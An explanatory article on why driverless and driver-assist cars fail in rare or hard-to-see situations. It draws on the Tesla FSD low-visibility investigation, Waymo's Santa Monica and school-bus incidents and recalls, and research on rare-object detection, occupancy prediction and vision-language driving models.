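NHTSA (2026) states that it will assess whether FSD can detect that its view has degraded and alert the driver in time to respond, which is a narrower subject than pedestrian detection. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, according to passages quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead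 or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that limitations in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

A vehicle ahead is about the most familiar object on a road, so the unusual part of these failures was the light, fog or dust, not the object's class. If a faint outline remained in the picture, a network trained on more such pictures might have found it. If glare had erased the outline, even a perfect object concept could not have helped, and the system needed to detect the loss of visibility. The public findings don't establish which of these happened in the fatal crash. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page are Tesla's redactions or requests for them.

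Jalopnik argues that radar, which FSD stopped using in 2021, would have detected obstacles that the cameras missed. This is plausible because fog and glare have little effect on radar. But the car in Tempe had radar and lidar, and its software still mislabelled the person those sensors had detected.

NHTSA asked Tesla for more information on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter still calls the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver "potential", so the agency had not yet concluded that the cars have a defect. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item from 快科技, cites a report by the website Electrek that NHTSA also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us". If this account is right, those records may show what Tesla's engineers knew about the limits of cameras.

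### A child behind a parked car

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports, based on the NTSB's first summary, that she was crossing 24th Street away from the corner and that the car was empty. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

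Waymo says its car recognized the child. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes the company's statement that the car "immediately detected" her as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The car's sensors had nothing to classify until she emerged. Waymo also says, based on its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

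If both brake at 7 m/s², the Waymo car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the modelled driver needs about 1.3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The driver therefore starts braking about 2.3 metres, or 0.3 seconds, later. A computer could well react that much faster than a person. The 14 mph figure is still Waymo's estimate, and it assumes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph on that street.

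The car's speed matters as much as its reaction. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Using Waymo's figures, that amount is 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car braking equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The margin is thin given how rounded the figures are, but the calculation shows how much difference a slightly lower speed can make. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably above the 15 mph school-zone limit moments before the crash, but this is the site's interpretation and the NTSB has not made it a finding.

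The surroundings also suggested that a child might appear. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation five days after the crash, notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Relying on background can mislead a classifier about what an object is, but here the background was good evidence of what might be behind the SUV, and a careful driver would have used it to choose a speed.

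The NTSB has confirmed where and how the collision happened and that the injuries were minor. It has not determined the probable cause, and according to its preliminary account, all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. These include the two claims central to Waymo's defence, that the car detected the girl at the first possible moment and that an attentive driver would have hit her harder. Investigators could test the first claim with the car's sensor recordings. The second depends on what speed a careful driver would have chosen beside a row of double-parked cars outside a school.

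## How driving systems handle objects they have rarely or never seen

A driving system can fail on an object in plain view because its training data contained few or no objects like it. This differs from the Santa Monica case, where the girl was out of sight until the last moment. Developers respond in four main ways: they search for more rare examples, have the system detect obstacles without classifying them, use models trained on much broader data, or let the car request help from a person.

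### Finding more rare examples

A fleet of cars records far more objects than people can label, so developers have to choose which ones to label. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, argue that labelling the objects on which the current detector is wrong or uncertain wastes much of the effort, because many of them are hard to detect without being rare. If only a few laser pulses reach a distant car behind a hedge, labelling a thousand similar cars won't supply the missing detail. A flatbed trailer ten metres away is fully visible, so a detector that fails on it would probably improve with more labelled trailers.

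The researchers, who all worked at Waymo, measure rarity with the detector's own internal representation. They take the list of numbers, x, that a lidar-based detector computes for each object it finds, and estimate how densely the other objects crowd around that point. The score is

r = −log p(x)

where p is the density, so a high score means that few objects have a similar representation. To estimate p, they train a second network, called a normalizing flow, to turn the lists into new lists, z, that follow a standard bell curve. The density of the original list is then

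log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if the network doubles all distances, the objects were packed twice as tightly before the stretching, so p(x) is twice p(z). If the stretching is the same everywhere, an object four standard deviations from the centre of a one-dimensional bell curve has a density about 3,000 times lower than one at the centre, and a score 8 points higher.

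Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They trained five copies of the detector from different random starting weights and measured how much the copies' confidence in each object varied. If the five confidence scores for an object are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.10, while full agreement gives zero. Disagreement can mean that an object is rare or hard, so they kept only objects within 50 metres with more than 200 laser points.

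They tested both methods on Waymo's public driving recordings. The detector started with human labels for a tenth of the recordings, and each method then chose 1,268 more objects for people to label, about 3% of the remainder. Vehicles longer than 7 metres served as known rare cases.

| How the method chose objects | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
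| Disagreement, without distant or sparse objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without distant or sparse objects | 31.9% |

Two comparisons support the distinction. Removing the hard objects nearly doubled the yield of the disagreement method. In the other comparison, the researchers used the correct labels to pick objects that the detector had got wrong or was unsure of. This favoured difficult examples, and training on them helped little.

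The gain in detection was large. Average precision (AP) combines missed objects and false alarms in one score. It is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, averaged over settings that find more and more of the objects. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Labels for training | AP on large vehicles |
|---|---|
| A tenth from people, the rest from a program | 43.6% |
| The same, with people labelling the chosen 3% | 57.1% |
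| All from people | 60.2% |

The paper's main result is a 31% relative gain over the starting score, or 13.5 percentage points. This is about four-fifths of the gain from labelling everything by hand. With 6% of the objects chosen instead of 3%, the detector did as well as it would have with full human labelling.

Even with full human labelling, the detector scored 60% on large vehicles and 90% on those of ordinary size. Better selection can't close that gap if the recordings contain too few lorries and trailers. Long vehicles may also be harder to box accurately, since only part of one is visible from a car beside it. The recordings total about six and a half hours, and Jiang and colleagues say that a larger collection would be more informative. The method also computes a score only for objects that the detector has already found. A pedestrian in a Halloween costume, one of the paper's examples,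 gets no score if the detector doesn't mark anything there. The experiments covered only vehicles.

The rarest "vehicles" the method found included a motorcycle under a trailer, a truck's loading ramp and several labelling mistakes. They have little in common, so labelling one probably helps little with the others. A detector that had learned what makes something a vehicle would depend less on this kind of search.

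### Rare classes in three dimensions

A flatbed trailer is an unusual member of a common class, whereas strollers and police officers are rare classes of their own. Standard tests have often left out such classes or merged them into broader ones. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) describes how the usual benchmark on nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". The benchmark also ignores strollers, so a detector can get an excellent score without ever finding one.

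The paper tests detectors on all 18 detailed classes and also keeps the broader groups, so "child" and "pedestrian" are both correct labels for a child. A softmax works poorly here because it makes the two correct labels compete. Giving each label its own yes-or-no probability avoids this problem.

Cameras helped most with the rarer classes. Using camera detections to filter the lidar detections raised AP by 4 to 11 points on the classes with medium or small numbers of examples. Such a filter can only discard boxes, so many of the objects the lidar detector labeled as strollers must have been something else. Changing the schedule of artificial alterations to the training data did not reliably help.

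A follow-up, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023), combines the outputs of separate camera and lidar detectors. It finds that a camera detector recognises rare classes more reliably if it only marks them in the 2D image, without estimating their distance, which the lidar can supply. To match the two sets of detections, the system projects the lidar boxes onto the image, where errors in estimated depth matter less.

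Combining the scores as probabilities worked best. Suppose a lidar detector gives an object a 30% chance of being a stroller rather than a bin, and a camera detector gives it 90%. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 3.9

or a 79% chance of a stroller. The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that a detector is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90%. Calibration is difficult for a class with few examples, because there are also few with which to check it.

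The follow-up also gives a detector partial credit for reasonable mistakes, such as calling a child an adult. This is fair if the car only needs to detect that a person is there, but less fair if it has to predict what the person will do.

### Detecting filled space without a name

Searching recordings will not find every object that can fall off a lorry, but occupancy prediction does not need a list of them. It divides the space around the car into small cells, called voxels, and a network estimates the probability that each one is filled. The car can then plan a path through the empty cells without identifying an obstacle as a mattress or a cow. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software ignored an unlabelled object unless it was already in the car's path.

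Engineers can use laser measurements to get training data on which cells of space are filled or empty, without naming any objects. The cell where a laser pulse reflects is filled, and the cells the pulse crossed on its way are empty. Cells behind the surface remain unknown. A network can then learn to estimate these labels from camera pictures alone.

The cells have to be fairly coarse because halving their width multiplies their number by eight. With cells 40 centimetres across, a region 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high already contains 640,000 of them. A plank 10 centimetres high fits in the same cell as the road beneath it, so the network may label that cell as road.

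Occ3D, a public benchmark released in 2023, tests whether a network can predict which cells in a 3D grid are filled and what fills them. The predictions of the benchmark's own camera-based network overlapped with the true cells by about 42% for cars, but only about 8% for "others", the objects outside the named classes. The 8% understates how well the network could avoid these objects, because a cell counts as wrong even if the network correctly predicted that it was filled but gave it the wrong name. A better measure for avoidance would score only whether cells are filled or empty, and report the result separately for unnamed objects.

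Ordinary detectors do badly on such objects too. CODA, a 2022 collection of 1,500 driving scenes, has more than 30 kinds of unusual road objects. Standard detectors trained on large driving collections had an average recall of at most 12.8% on it. Recall is the share of objects found, averaged here over increasingly strict requirements for the position of the box. A detector designed to find objects outside its list of labels was also unreliable.

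Some other benchmarks for unknown obstacles require systems to score how unusual each pixel is. A common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that a system wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. An error rate of 1% would be about 20,000 pixels in a two-million-pixel image, and if they form patches on the road, the car may brake for shadows or repaired asphalt.

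The density score from rare-example mining can serve a similar purpose. When Jiang and colleagues tested the vehicle detector's density model on pedestrians, it assigned them much lower probabilities than vehicles. But the researchers supplied the pedestrians' correct boxes, so the test shows that the model can flag an object as strange once something else has located it.

The sensor determines whether occupancy prediction still relies on appearance statistics. Lidar detects a surface whatever it looks like. A camera-based network has to infer depth from the image, and it may have learned that smooth dark regions near the bottom are nearly always road. It could then classify the space occupied by a dark tarpaulin lying there as empty.

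A label still adds information that filled cells lack. Suppose a child and a bin of the same size stand a metre from the path of a car travelling at 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 1.6 seconds and about 9 metres to stop. A child running at 3 m/s can be in its path after a third of a second. If the car waits to detect movement before braking, it may be too late, so it has to slow down when it recognises a child, even one standing still. Treating every unlabelled object as a possible child would be safe, but the car would have to pass every unlabelled bin very slowly.

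Names also matter for objects a car may drive over, such as an empty plastic bag, and for objects with legal meaning. A stopped school bus fills much the same cells as a parked coach, but US law treats the two very differently when the school bus's red lights are flashing.

### Vision-language models and generated scenes

Vision-language models might supply names and meanings that a driving company's recordings lack. Their training data, which consists of pictures and text from the web, probably includes examples of mattresses, horse-drawn carriages and people in dinosaur costumes. Engineers can train such a model further to turn the car's camera pictures into a path for the next few seconds. This is called end-to-end driving because one model handles every step from the pictures to the path.

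*WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from Waymo, tests such models on rare situations. It contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving, showing situations that Waymo says occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that is a share of driving time, collecting them took at least 40,000 hours of driving. The segments include pedestrians, cyclists, hidden objects and strange behaviour by other road users, so many of them show rare events involving common objects.

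An unusual event may have several good responses, such as stopping or steering around an obstacle. Comparing a model's path only with the recorded car's path would penalise other good responses. Waymo therefore had people rate alternative paths, and its Rater Feedback Score rewards a model for planning a path close to one they rated highly. Waymo published the ratings for 479 validation segments but withheld those for 1,505 test segments, which makes it harder for a team to tune a model to the test ratings.

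An outside team won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset with Poutine, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that scored 7.99 out of 10 on the test segments. This is better evidence than a developer's test of its own product because the team didn't control the scoring. *HERMES* (2026) describes another driving system that uses vision-language models. Its developers added their own annotations of the rare situations to the dataset and evaluated the system on that version, so any gain needs confirmation on data they did not annotate.

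Both kinds of test are open-loop, so the model proposes a path but doesn't control the car, and the recording continues unchanged. In real driving, a small steering error changes the next image, which can lead to a larger error. An average score can also hide a dangerous failure, because doing very badly in one scene out of a hundred barely lowers it. A model can also plan the right path without recognising the hazard, for example by slowing down when the car in front does.

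A driving model with the weakness that Vo and colleagues found in their experiment with five-legged dogs might recognise a school bus but miss that its stop arm is out, since most pictures of school buses show the arm folded in. The models in that study date from 2025 and were not trained for driving, so the results don't show that driving models fail this way, but they are a reason to test driving models on altered scenes.

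Developers can also generate rare events by inserting a fallen ladder into a recording, or by having a video generator produce a whole street with a horse on it, and then use the result for training or testing. This is cheap and safe, and it lets them vary one thing at a time. For example, they could have a pedestrian make the same crossing in a hundred different costumes, much as IIHS did with four outfits on a track.

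Scene generators also learn from examples, and those that Udandarao and colleagues tested often failed on rare objects, which are the ones a developer would want them to generate. A driving system that succeeds on generated scenes may have learned what the generator's horses look like. The fair test is to train the system on generated scenes and measure how much it improves on real recordings of the same rare event, including recordings that neither it nor the generator trained on.

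### Asking a person

A driverless car that can't interpret a scene may be able to stop and request remote assistance. A person elsewhere then gives the car information or advice, while the car's software still does the driving.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction while the bus was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it was daylight with clear weather, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

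Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Human drivers make this mistake too, and the passing traffic may have made the scene look less like a school stop to the agent. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. The agent may have had a poor picture, misread a good one, or misunderstood the question.

The car's recognition was uncertain, but its software had suggested the correct description and the car had stopped. The error was in the answer, which the software then acted on even though the lights and arms were still in front of its cameras.

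A simple calculation shows why one answer should not be enough. Suppose the software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.18

which is a probability of about 16%. Waiting costs the car perhaps half a minute, while driving on means a one-in-six chance of illegally passing a bus as children board. With these numbers, the car should keep waiting until its own sensors detect that the arms have folded back, or until a second person confirms the answer. The NTSB's account doesn't include the probabilities that Waymo's software computed, or how it weighs an agent's reply.

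Remote assistance takes time, so it suits a stationary car far better than one approaching an obstacle at 45 mph. It also depends on the software detecting when it needs help, and a system that gives a wrong label with high confidence won't request it. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote agents.

### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

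The Austin case followed a recall meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that first drew federal attention, in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

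Waymo gave its explanation in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software has a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

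On this account, the error occurred because the rule overrode the duty to wait for a school bus with its signals on, not because the cars mistook the bus for something else. A car had to identify a priority vehicle before the rule could apply, and a better concept of a school bus would not have prevented the error. Waymo's fix, which reached all the affected cars by 17 November, stops the rule from overriding that duty.

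The faulty August software release does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The August release can't have caused any violations that came before it. Cars also kept passing buses after the fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

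Waymo told the same newspaper that it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district had lent seven buses from different manufacturers for tests with two Waymo cars. Collecting light patterns makes sense if Waymo suspected that its software sometimes failed to recognise the signals. A network could recognise every school bus and still misjudge lights that flash in an unfamiliar pattern or in low sun, because it has to learn the state of the signals separately. The January question covered both the bus and its signals, so it doesn't show which of the two the software had trouble identifying.

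### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The agency, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo completed the fix and that it will look for their causes.

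Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it did not end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period since then is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after 17 November 2025.

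Waymo's defence has a similar weakness. The company says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, as well as a decision by the police, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Waymo may have improved, and its own count of encounters could confirm this if it gave the figures to NHTSA.

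NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) documents a clearer recognition failure than the school-bus cases. It covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. The table compares the two sets of events.

| Event | What the cars did | Did recognition fail? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations, September to November 2025 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on | No, according to Waymo: a rule about priority vehicles was at fault |
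| Austin, 19 December 2025 | Slowed but did not fully stop | Unknown |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, asked, received a wrong answer and drove on | Partly: the software was unsure, and the agent was wrong |
| Phoenix, six events in April 2026 | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Yes, according to Waymo |
| San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May 2026 | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Possibly: Waymo also blames the priority given to avoiding other hazards |

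Construction zones are common, but each has its own arrangement of signs, cones and machines, so a particular layout may be new to the system. Waymo's remedy improves recognition and changes the system's priorities. It also makes the car slow down when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone, so slowing down no longer requires a confident classification.

A company can also keep its cars away from situations they handle badly. Waymo restricted motorway driving after the construction-zone events until it had a remedy. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses carry children. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply, and the district told CBS News that the company had refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). In *NTSB Investigates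 Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what standard a company should use to decide when documented violations require it to stop, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Either measure would have protected the children while engineers found out why the cars passed stopped buses.
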